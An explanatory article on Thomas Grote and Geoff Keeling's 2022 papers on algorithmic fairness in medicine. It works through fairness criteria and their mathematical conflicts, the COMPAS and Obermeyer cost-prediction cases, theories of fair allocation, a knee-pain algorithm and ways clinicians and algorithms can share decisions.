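# Thomas Grote and Geoff Keeling on algorithmic fairness in medicine

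## What did Grote and Keeling write about, and how is an algorithm's fairness measured?

Algorithmic fairness in medicine concerns whether the programs that help clinicians diagnose, treat and prioritise patients work equally well for different social groups. Many of these programs are built with machine learning, which means they derive their rules from past cases instead of receiving them from a programmer. The usual worry is that they work less well for women and ethnic minorities, and so add to long-standing inequalities in care. In two papers published in 2022, the philosophers Thomas Grote and Geoff Keeling consider whether machine learning can reduce these inequalities or can at best avoid adding to them.

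Grote worked at the Ethics and Philosophy Lab of the University of Tübingen. Keeling held posts at Stanford and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. According to the Sowerby Philosophy & Medicine Project, he wrote his doctorate on the ethics of automated vehicles. In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, published online on 20 January 2022, Grote and Keeling conclude that an algorithm's unequal accuracy does not by itself settle whether patients receive fair treatment. They think fairness ultimately depends on whether medical resources go to patients in proportion to their claims on them, and that a clinician who knows of a bias may be able to correct for it. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, published on 31 August 2022, they go further and defend the use of "affirmative algorithms", which learn from diverse data and perform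 better for traditionally disadvantaged patients than for others, provided that the final decisions, such as the diagnoses clinicians reach with their help, are fair.

Both works present arguments rather than original experiments. Grote and Keeling rely on statistical measures of fairness in each, but deny that these measures capture everything that matters to fairness.

### How a classifier learns and how it errs

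A classifier is an algorithm that sorts cases into categories, such as patients who have a condition and patients who do not. In their January paper, Grote and Keeling imagine a hospital that wants to predict which patients will have a heart attack within the next year. The developer collects records of past patients that include details such as their medical conditions, weight, diet, ancestry and employment. Each record also has a label showing whether the patient had a heart attack within the year. The algorithm starts with random parameters (the internal numbers that fix how much each feature counts), so its first predictions are useless. The developer runs it over the records and revises the parameters whenever a prediction doesn't match the label, until the algorithm predicts well.

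This is a slight simplification, because most methods adjust the parameters according to the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so even a correct but uncertain prediction leads to a small change. The developer then tests the algorithm on patients whose records were not used in training, because an algorithm can learn patterns that hold only in its training records.

What comes out is often a score, say a 30% risk, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more of the people who are ill and raises more false alarms. At any given threshold there are four possible results. A true positive is a patient with the condition whom the algorithm flags, and a false negative is a patient with the condition whom it misses. A false positive is a patient without the condition whom it flags anyway, and a true negative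 is a patient without the condition whom it leaves alone. Writing TP, FN, FP and TN for the number of patients of each kind, the standard measures are:

- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP)
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP)

Each measure is a share of a different group of people. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the algorithm flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the condition whom it fails to flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

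A statistical fairness criterion requires one or more of these measures to be equal across groups. Predictive parity asks for the same positive predictive value, so that a positive result is equally trustworthy whoever receives it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two criteria that concern error rates instead. Equalized odds requires the prediction to be independent of group membership once the true outcome is fixed:

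P(flagged | group 1, outcome y) = P(flagged | group 2, outcome y), for y = has the condition and y = does not have it

This means that false positive rates and false negative rates are both equal across groups. Equality of opportunity is weaker because it requires the equation to hold only for people with the outcome that counts as positive. In lending, where the positive outcome is repayment, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group. In diagnosis, the algorithm must be equally likely to detect illness in ill people from every group, so false negative rates must be equal.

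Equalized odds adds one requirement to equality of opportunity: people who would default on a loan must have an equal chance of getting it by mistake. Grote and Keeling define both measures correctly in their January paper, but their plain-language explanation of equalized odds gets this requirement wrong. They describe it as an equal chance of wrongly refusing a loan to someone who would repay, which equality of opportunity already guarantees.

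A simpler criterion, known as independence or demographic parity, requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group. It fits diagnosis badly because, if a disease is twice as common in one group, an algorithm that made no mistakes would violate it. Hardt and colleagues object to it for this reason, but *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still lists it among the three prominent families of fairness criteria, alongside equal error rates and equal predictive value.

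### Why the criteria conflict

An algorithm generally cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, even though both seem to require that it work equally well for everyone. In August, Grote and Keeling illustrated this with a condition that is more common among white patients than among Black patients. They gave no figures, so suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, with base rates (the share who have the condition) of 20% for white patients and 10% for Black patients. Suppose also that in both groups 80% of positive predictions are correct and the algorithm misses 20% of the true cases.

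| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (TP) | 160 | 80 |
| Missed (FN) | 40 | 20 |
| Do not have the condition | 800 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 40 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False negative rate | 40/200 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 20/900 = 2.2% |

The algorithm satisfies predictive parity and equality of opportunity. It fails equalized odds, because a healthy white patient is more than twice as likely as a healthy Black patient to get a false alarm.

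In the August paper, Grote and Keeling word their definitions differently. They express both error rates "relative to the Black population" and relative to the white population, which literally means as shares of the whole group. On that reading, the table's figures give a false negative rate of 4% for white patients (40 of 1,000) and 2% for Black patients (20 of 1,000), although the algorithm misses one in five sick patients in each group. Their definition of predictive parity uses the same phrase, so even a perfect algorithm would fail it on a literal reading whenever base rates differ. Their argument doesn't depend on this wording, and the impossibility results they cite use the standard denominators.

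The false positive rates in the table follow from the other numbers. Let p be the base rate in a group. The share of the whole group that has the condition and gets flagged is p × (1 − FNR). For every correct positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so false positives make up p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share without the condition, gives the false positive rate:

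FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the white patients and 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.022 for the Black patients. Chouldechova (2017) used this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that an instrument with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates when base rates differ. If the second and third factors are the same in both groups, a difference in the first makes the false positive rates differ. Grote and Keeling slightly overstate the result when they write that the false positive and false negative rates will then differ. At least one of them must differ, and in the table only the false positive rate does.

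A developer can choose which measure differs between the groups. Raising the false positive rate for Black patients to 5%, while still missing 20% of cases, would produce 45 false alarms alongside 80 correct ones, so a positive result for them would be right only 64% of the time. The developer could instead keep predictive parity at 80% and lower the white false positive rate to 2.2%. The algorithm could then flag only about 71 of the 200 white patients who are ill, missing the other 64%. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) start with equal error rates in clinical prediction. Their example is a test that detects 80% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people in two groups, with base rates of 20% and 30%. A positive result is right 50% of the time in the first group and about 63% in the second.

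There are two exceptions. If base rates are equal, the first factor is the same for both groups and the criteria can hold together, but they won't necessarily. If prediction is perfect, every positive is correct, so the second factor and the false positive rate are zero in both groups. The equation requires only that there be no false positives, so an algorithm that never raised a false alarm and missed 20% of cases in each group would also satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. But its negative results would be less reliable for white patients, because 4.8% of those it cleared would be ill (40 of 840), compared with 2.2% of the Black patients it cleared (20 of 920).

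For scores, as opposed to yes-or-no classifications, perfection really is necessary. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a score of 30%, about 30% should have the condition. The other two are that people with the condition should receive the same average score in both groups, and that people without it should as well. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

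p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

Two groups with different base rates can have the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0.

Relaxing the three conditions does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the prediction is approximately perfect. In 2025 Benger and Ligett mapped the tradeoff between relaxed versions of equal error rates and equal predictive value. They found a smooth frontier along which improving one worsens the other, at least when a person's group can be determined from the data. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so a clinician's risk estimates are under the same constraint as an algorithm's. This matters for Grote and Keeling's later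 argument, because shifting attention from the algorithm to the clinician does not remove the conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, and American courts use such scores in decisions about bail, parole and sentencing. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk. The journalists concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

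Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and the journalists' own figures roughly support this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' calculations were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova pointed out that with rates so far apart, any threshold that gives predictive parity must give unequal error rates.

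Those base rates are too high. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling the data raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake shifted the predictive values but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, since each of those rates is a share of people with the same outcome and does not depend on how many such people the dataset contains.

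The dispute was therefore about which measure of fairness the tool should satisfy. A judge who sees a high score wants to know what share of people with that score go on to reoffend, and predictive parity makes that share the same for both races. In its reply to the company, ProPublica took the side of the defendants, especially those wrongly classified as future criminals. A defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate. Mathematics does not determine which of the two measures should take priority.

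It is unclear how much of this applies to hospitals. Grote and Keeling use COMPAS partly as a contrast to medicine, and Paulus and Kent suggest why the two might differ. A defendant always prefers a lower risk score, even if it is inaccurate. A patient deciding with a doctor whether to have an operation usually wants an accurate estimate, since a false positive may lead to needless surgery and a false negative may leave a treatable disease untreated. Paulus and Kent therefore hold that the fairness criteria matter mainly where interests conflict, as when a hospital uses predictions to ration transplants or intensive care beds. They add that in other cases an algorithm can still be biased through its data or design, and can harm one group more than another.

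## What makes a medical algorithm biased, and when is the bias unfair?

A difference in error rates is not enough to establish what caused it or whether anyone was wronged. In their January paper, Grote and Keeling separate these questions by distinguishing three notions of bias: formal, substantive and normative. In one of their two invented cases, a hospital uses an algorithm to examine images for skin cancer, and its accuracy is 20% lower for Black patients than for white patients. In the other, an algorithm monitors patients and refers them to intensive care once their risk score passes a threshold, but women are, on average, more seriously ill than men at the same score.

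### Three notions of bias

An algorithm is formally biased if its predictions are less accurate for patients who have some property than for patients who lack it. The skin cancer algorithm meets this definition. Any property counts, so if the hospital's Black patients were exactly the patients from one district, the algorithm would also be formally biased against residents of that district. Every imperfect algorithm is formally biased, because being one of the patients it misclassifies is itself a property. Grote and Keeling accept that formal bias may therefore not matter to justice.

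The definition is also too narrow, at least if accuracy means the share of correct results. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a disease test for 100 "Greens" and 100 "Blues". The test gives the right result for 74 Greens and 73 Blues, so it is almost equally accurate for both groups. But it misses 6 of the 66 ill Greens (9%) and 22 of the 38 ill Blues (58%). The intensive care case could be similar, because women's scores there are too low for their condition, which can happen even if the algorithm is right equally often for both sexes.

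An algorithm is substantively biased only if the property in question explains its lower accuracy. The skin cancer algorithm was trained on too few images of dark skin, so having dark skin helps to explain its mistakes, while living in a particular district does not. Grote and Keeling add that one property can explain something that another does not, even if anything with one must also have the other, as with a triangle's three sides and three angles. The substantive notion is useful in practice because developers can use the explanation to work out what to change.

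Normative bias is bias that is morally wrong. If an algorithm were less accurate for people who play golf, Grote and Keeling would call this a flaw in the model but not necessarily a moral wrong, because playing golf is not morally relevant in the way that race, ethnicity and gender are. They are concerned with groups whose members are vulnerable across a wide range of social settings. They leave open whether to compare such groups or instead compare individuals with similar properties, and how finely to divide a population into groups.

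### Where bias comes from

Grote and Keeling name three sources of bias. The training data may contain too few patients from a group, medical professionals may have treated the group worse in the past, or the developer may have chosen the wrong thing to predict.

Under-representation explains the skin cancer case, and it is hard to avoid. A university hospital in Central Europe will probably have far fewer Black patients than white ones. Developers could merge the hospital's records with those of hospitals elsewhere, or persuade more members of the missing groups to donate data. Both options put patients' privacy at risk, because someone might use machine learning to re-identify them from anonymous records. In the worst case that Grote and Keeling describe, genetic data leak and an insurer or employer learns of a person's predisposition to disease.

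Grote and Keeling conclude that minorities risk unfair treatment whether developers collect too little data about them or a disproportionate amount. With too little data, the algorithm will probably make more mistakes about members of the minority. If developers collect a disproportionate amount, those members bear a disproportionate risk to their privacy. However, the privacy risk falls on those who donate data, while every later patient from the group gains from the better predictions. Consent and secure storage can also reduce the privacy risk, which makes the dilemma less severe.

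More data won't help if the records themselves are biased. Doctors tend to underdiagnose and undertreat pain in Black patients, and an algorithm that learns from their decisions may learn to do the same. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this, because the labels in the test data come from the same doctors. Grote and Keeling also classify clinical trials' recruitment of too few women and members of ethnic minorities as human bias. That looks more like under-representation, so these sources of bias overlap.

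### The algorithm that predicted costs

Grote and Keeling give a real example of a badly chosen target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

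The researchers obtained the scores, the input data and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

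At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

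The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from its target, each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Since everyone in the sample had insurance, the researchers point to other obstacles to treatment, including transport, work and child care, as well as distrust and discrimination. As long as those obstacles remain, an algorithm that forecasts costs accurately will underestimate the needs of Black patients.

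Grote and Keeling describe the mechanism slightly wrongly when they write that health costs were "the main predictor". A predictor is an input, and past costs were among the inputs, but the bias arose because cost was what the algorithm predicted. Deleting past costs from the inputs would therefore not have removed the source of the bias, because the algorithm would still have predicted costs from diagnoses, medications and other data. Even so, Grote and Keeling classify the case correctly and rightly conclude that developers should consider the social context when they choose a target.

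Obermeyer and colleagues tested that remedy by training three algorithms in the same way on different targets:

| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs that fell in this 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but made cost forecasts somewhat less accurate. None of the three comes near 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no one knows in advance. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This required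 no extra data from Black patients, so the data dilemma does not arise for this kind of bias.

The study also offers some evidence on whether doctors correct such a bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The result suggests that clinicians will do little about a bias they haven't been told about. It does not refute Grote and Keeling's view that a clinician who knows of a bias may be able to correct for it, because the doctors presumably didn't know about this one.

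### Sharing the harm of mistakes

Grote and Keeling find Hellman's "error ratio parity" the most promising statistical criterion of fairness for medicine. No diagnostic method is infallible, so they want the harms of its mistakes to fall fairly on different groups, and medical testers already routinely report false positive and false negative rates. They imagine a skin cancer algorithm with slightly more false negatives for Black patients and slightly more false positives for white patients, and they consider the outcome fair if the harms to the two groups are equal.

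Hellman's version of the criterion requires the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to be the same in each group. She argues that the right action depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as on what is likely to be true. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, even though infection is very unlikely, because a missed case would be fatal. Anyone who sets an algorithm's threshold makes a similar judgement, and if the ratio differs between groups, the designer may have weighed false positives and false negatives differently for each group. Grote and Keeling, by contrast, say the ratio need not be identical.

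The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients are screened for skin cancer, that 100 in each group have it, and that one missed cancer does as much harm as five false alarms. The table compares the results for white patients with two possible sets of results for Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients, case A | Black patients, case B |
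|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| False alarms | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Ratio of false positive to false negative rate | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Total harm, in false alarms | 10 × 5 + 50 = 100 | 12 × 5 + 40 = 100 | 20 × 5 + 100 = 200 |

In case A the harms are equal, so the algorithm is fair on Grote and Keeling's reading, but it fails Hellman's criterion. In case B the algorithm makes twice as many mistakes of each kind for Black patients but still satisfies her criterion. Grote and Keeling's version seems better suited to medicine, since hardly anyone would call case B fair.

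Their version depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. They don't supply this weighting, though they acknowledge the problem. Case A does more harm to Black patients if a missed cancer counts as ten false alarms (160 against 150), but more to white patients if it counts as two (70 against 64). They also don't say whether to compare harm per patient screened or per patient who is ill. Skin cancer is much more common in white people, so an algorithm that missed the same share of cancers in each group would harm more white patients. With equal false alarms, harm per patient screened would be equal only if the algorithm missed a larger share of the cancers in Black patients, which is an odd requirement for fairness.

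Hellman writes that a lack of parity on her measure is "not constitutive of unfairness", because base rates alone can make the ratios differ even if everyone faces the same standard of evidence. She treats an unequal ratio as a reason to check for errors in the data about one group and for signs that the algorithm carries an earlier injustice into a new area.

Grote and Keeling themselves object that error ratio parity is purely formal, so it gives no guidance on which groups to compare or what fairness in medicine should achieve. They also object that a developer could satisfy it by making one group worse off. In case B, the harms would become equal if white patients also suffered 20 missed cancers and 100 false alarms, but no Black patient would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a problem for any criterion that requires only equality.

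### Which data an algorithm may use

Grote and Keeling therefore look beyond outcomes and ask whether the procedure makes a fair outcome likely. Deleting race from the data is not enough, because in a segregated city a person's postcode or income can reveal it. Borrowing from Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, they say developers should identify which data are a morally acceptable basis for inferences, explain why those data are relevant and acceptable for the particular prediction, and establish whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

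These conditions are sensible but incomplete. They concern the data an algorithm draws inferences from, and Grote and Keeling do not explicitly extend them to the target. The cost algorithm used relevant insurance records, left out race and predicted its target well, so it might have met the conditions.

It is harder to say whether medical algorithms should use racial categories. Grote and Keeling worry first that using them encourages people to treat differences in health as biological when the causes are social, which can hide structural injustice. They do not try to settle whether the categories have any biological reality. They also worry that machine learning uses correlations without any background theory of what the labels mean, and that it is often hard to see how complex models reach a prediction. They mention a proposal by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus for causal tests. For example,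 if a model of health need contains no data on access to care, its developers should work out how access affects costs and how ethnicity affects access.

Hellman is more favourable to using race. A trait may predict an outcome well in one group and badly in another, and an algorithm with data on race can use the trait for the first group and ignore it for the second. She argues that this can make predictions both more accurate and fairer. However, it helps only if the developer has chosen a suitable target. Data on race would not have fixed the cost algorithm, because a better forecast of costs would still have understated Black patients' needs.

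### Claims and medical need

Grote and Keeling begin their account of fairness with formal fairness, the impartial application of rules. They consider it necessary in general but not sufficient, because a triage algorithm that always put white patients first would apply its rule impartially and still be unfair. They then draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness consists in satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A claim is a duty owed to the person herself. Grote and Keeling say that a patient has a claim on a resource if she has a medical need for it. They call this a simplification, since other factors such as age may affect how strong a claim is.

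Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate Broome's formula with a debt. Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. Giving Abram 10 and Benvolio 30 is fair, because each recovers half of what he is owed. But giving them 5 and 15 would be just as fair according to Broome, because his theory only compares how well people's claims are satisfied. In a passage quoted in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome accepts that fairness can be perfect even if every candidate gets nothing.

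Broome's theory therefore permits levelling down, which Grote and Keeling had just criticized error ratio parity for allowing. They avoid the problem by requiring "the greatest proportional satisfaction" of claims, which rules out leaving resources unused. This requirement is closer to the philosopher Brad Hooker's amended version of the theory than to Broome's own, but they do not mention that they depart from Broome.

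The theory explains well what was wrong with the cost algorithm. If the number of chronic conditions is a reasonable measure of need, Black patients at the threshold had stronger claims than white patients with the same score, but the algorithm treated the two groups' claims as equal. Grote and Keeling generalise from such cases. They argue that because an algorithm assesses need, directly or indirectly, it leads to unfair allocation if it is less accurate for a morally important group. When a clinician makes the final decision, unfairness also depends on whether the clinician fails to correct the bias.

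This argument proves more than Grote and Keeling seem to want. If patients' claims rest on medical need, a golfer whose illness the algorithm overlooks has as strong a claim as anyone else with that illness. The allocation is unfair to him too, and would be even if the algorithm made such mistakes equally often in every group. Grote and Keeling can reply that not all unfair treatment is morally reprehensible, as they say when discussing the golf example. But then medical need cannot explain why bias against women or Black patients is worse than bias against golfers. They would need a further account of discrimination, which they do not develop in the paper.

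Broome's theory is also difficult to apply. A hospital cannot divide one intensive care bed between two patients in proportion to their needs. For indivisible goods, Broome recommends a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better chances. In *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015) object that the right chances are almost impossible to calculate.

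### Fairness beyond distribution

Some philosophers doubt that fairness is only a matter of who gets what. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, argue that the debate on medical algorithms has wrongly reduced fairness to the absence of bias. Their account has three components, two of which come from John Rawls. Fair equality of opportunity means that social circumstances should not limit people's real chances, and the difference principle concerns the prospects of the worst off. The third component, an equal right to justification, entitles patients to know the reasons for a decision and to contest it. All three rest on respect for patients both as equals and as particular individuals.

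Giovanola and Tiribelli would let algorithms use traits such as gender, age and race to identify people who may need extra support, but would provide it only to those who explicitly ask. An elderly patient may need help with an online application, or may resent the assumption that she does. They would also have the algorithm show patients the profile it has assigned them. Under their theory, unlike Broome's, a patient has a complaint if nobody will explain the algorithm to her, even if it gives her exactly the care she needs.

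The right to justification, however, would only weakly protect patients against the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found. No single patient could have noticed it, because it became visible only when researchers compared thousands of records. Giovanola and Tiribelli also call for auditing algorithms that detect and correct bias, and in a case like this patients would have to rely mainly on those audits.

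In *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, Heinrichs (2023) makes measurement central to justice. He examines an influential theory by Norman Daniels and James Sabin, which holds that decisions about limiting care are just if they come from a fair procedure. The reasons must be public, open to appeal, and accepted as relevant by fair-minded people, and some form of regulation must enforce the process. Heinrichs argues that requiring relevant reasons is too weak, because a procedure can disadvantage a group even when no one relies on an unacceptable reason.

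His clearest example is an American policy for allocating kidneys, which did not involve machine learning. The policy aimed to gain as many years of life as possible from each organ, adjusted for quality of life. This favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour received fewer transplants. A reformed policy gave less weight to matching, which narrowed the gap but gained less health from the available organs.

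Heinrichs concludes that decision-makers must measure how their principles affect different groups before they can claim that the people affected would accept those principles. Algorithms can help as a "measuring tape", even if they are unfit to make the decisions. He suggests that without the cost algorithm, researchers would probably not have identified the disparity in care and surely would not have quantified it. His objection also applies to Grote and Keeling's three conditions on data, because acceptable, relevant and accurate data can still lead to very unequal results.

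Heinrichs acknowledges that measurement cannot establish which results are just, and the kidney case shows why. If claims rest on medical need alone, a poor tissue match does not weaken a patient's claim to a kidney, and the reformed policy is fairer despite the loss in health. If a patient's expected benefit also strengthens their claim, the original policy is easier to defend.

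## Can an algorithm that works better for disadvantaged patients make care fairer?

In August, Grote and Keeling discussed an algorithm whose developers wanted to reduce an inequality in care. In 2021, Emma Pierson and co-authors, including Ziad Obermeyer, trained it to judge from X-rays the severity of knee osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of the joint. Doctors usually measure severity with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade (KLG), a five-step scale developed on white British patients in the 1950s. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. A doctor who trusts the grade may conclude that the extra pain doesn't come from the knee and prescribe painkillers where another patient would get surgery.

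### The knee pain algorithm

Pierson's team had X-rays and questionnaires from 4,172 patients, about a sixth of them Black. An algorithm trained only on radiologists' grades would have left out whatever those grades leave out. The team therefore trained its algorithm mainly to predict the pain that patients reported, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower scores mean worse pain. It tested the algorithm on 1,295 patients kept out of the training data.

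On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Adjusting for KLG reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so KLG accounted for 9% of the disparity. Adjusting for the algorithm's score reduced it to 6.1 points, so the algorithm accounted for 43%. Diverse training data explain part of this success. A version trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the disparity as KLG did, while versions trained on diverse samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much. The team also estimated that using the algorithm's score in place of KLG would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. But the algorithm is a weak guide to any one patient's pain, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for KLG.

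Grote and Keeling assume that this algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, which would make it an affirmative algorithm. They call the worry about such a bias speculative, and Pierson's team did not report one. If anything, the team's figures point the other way. Black patients reported pain 6.1 points worse than other patients with the same algorithmic score, so the algorithm still understated their pain relative to other patients', though less than KLG did. But this gap concerns calibration and does not show for which group the algorithm is more accurate. Grote and Keeling's argument can do without the assumption, since it concerns what would be permissible if an algorithm had such a bias, but they have no confirmed example of an affirmative algorithm.

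The cause of the pain gap is also in dispute. In Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), Pierson's co-author Jure Leskovec says "the pain is in the knee", because an algorithm given only X-rays could not otherwise detect it. But Grote and Keeling note that Pierson's team offered no causal explanation, and that stress or physically demanding work might be responsible, in which case surgery could do more harm than good.

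Their caution seems right, because an X-ray can predict things it has no causal connection with. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 article on the language used about AI, cites an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. Pierson's team checked for some shortcuts of this kind, and their algorithm still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and, in a separate check, for body mass index and the clinic where the X-ray was taken. These checks make it unlikely that the algorithm was merely detecting who was Black or poor, but the team could not say which features of the knee it used. More than half of the disparity also remained unexplained.

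More recent data confirm the mismatch between pain and X-rays. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) studied 33,553 patients of an American health system and sorted the 20,030 with suitable pain records into three groups. In one group, patients had severe pain (about 8 out of 10) but only moderate damage on X-rays, and 54% were Black. In another, patients had more damage but only half as much pain, and 29% were Black. Within three years, about 18% of the first group and 28% of the second had a knee replacement. The researchers had no data on income, insurance or psychological stress, so they could not identify the causes of the mismatch.

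### Algorithmic and final decisions

Grote and Keeling's defence of affirmative algorithms depends on distinguishing algorithmic decisions from final decisions, as they first did in their January paper. An algorithmic decision is the score or classification that an algorithm produces, and a final decision is what happens to the person as a result. In the COMPAS case, the risk score is the algorithmic decision and the judge's sentence is the final one. If no human is involved, as when an algorithm assigns hospital beds automatically, the two decisions are the same.

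In January, Grote and Keeling concluded that the fairness of an algorithmic decision has "merely instrumental importance" when a human makes the final decision. If a diagnostic algorithm is less accurate for a minority, but the clinician knows how large the bias is and properly allows for it, they find the bias morally uninteresting. In August they made the stronger claim that a patient has a complaint about fairness "only if and because, and to the extent that, the final decision is unfair". They mean complaints that patients share as members of a group, for example that diagnoses for women are less accurate because of a bias somewhere in the process.

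In Grote and Keeling's view, final decisions matter morally because they are what affects patients' wellbeing. The algorithm's fairness does not determine whether those decisions are fair, because the clinician may be biased or may correct an unfair algorithm.

These observations show that auditing the algorithm alone is not enough, but not that patients can complain only about final decisions. As Giovanola and Tiribelli argue, a patient can also object to how a decision was made, and Grote and Keeling set procedural conditions in January. Their reason also does not fully fit their own kind of complaint. A woman who received a correct diagnosis belongs to a group that receives less accurate diagnoses, but the inaccuracy has not harmed her wellbeing.

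### How clinicians and algorithms can work together

Whether a clinician can correct a biased algorithm depends on how the two share the work. Grote and Keeling describe three arrangements.

In the peer model, the clinician and the algorithm do the same task, and someone then reconciles their answers. One way is to average their probabilities. If the clinician estimates the probability of a diagnosis at 60% and the algorithm estimates it at 20%, the combined estimate is 40%. The other way is to treat the algorithm as a second opinion. If they agree, the clinician becomes more confident, and if they disagree, she has to weigh the reasons on both sides. Grote and Keeling worry that clinicians will rely too much on the algorithm, and that treatment recommendations will reflect its ranking instead of the patient's values.

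An algorithm may improve decisions more when people judge cases without seeing its advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the algorithm's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and an algorithm judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the advice breaks the tie. In simulations using over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, four of them medical, independent judgment was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

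The gain came from cases where the algorithm was right and the first person disagreed with it. People who saw the advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker chose it 71% of the time. When the algorithm was wrong, people who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tiebreakers rejected the algorithm's answer only 47% of the time. Using a tiebreaker was more accurate overall because the algorithms were right in 77% of cases. The method needs a second person for a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues did not compare patients from different social groups, so their results concern accuracy and not fairness.

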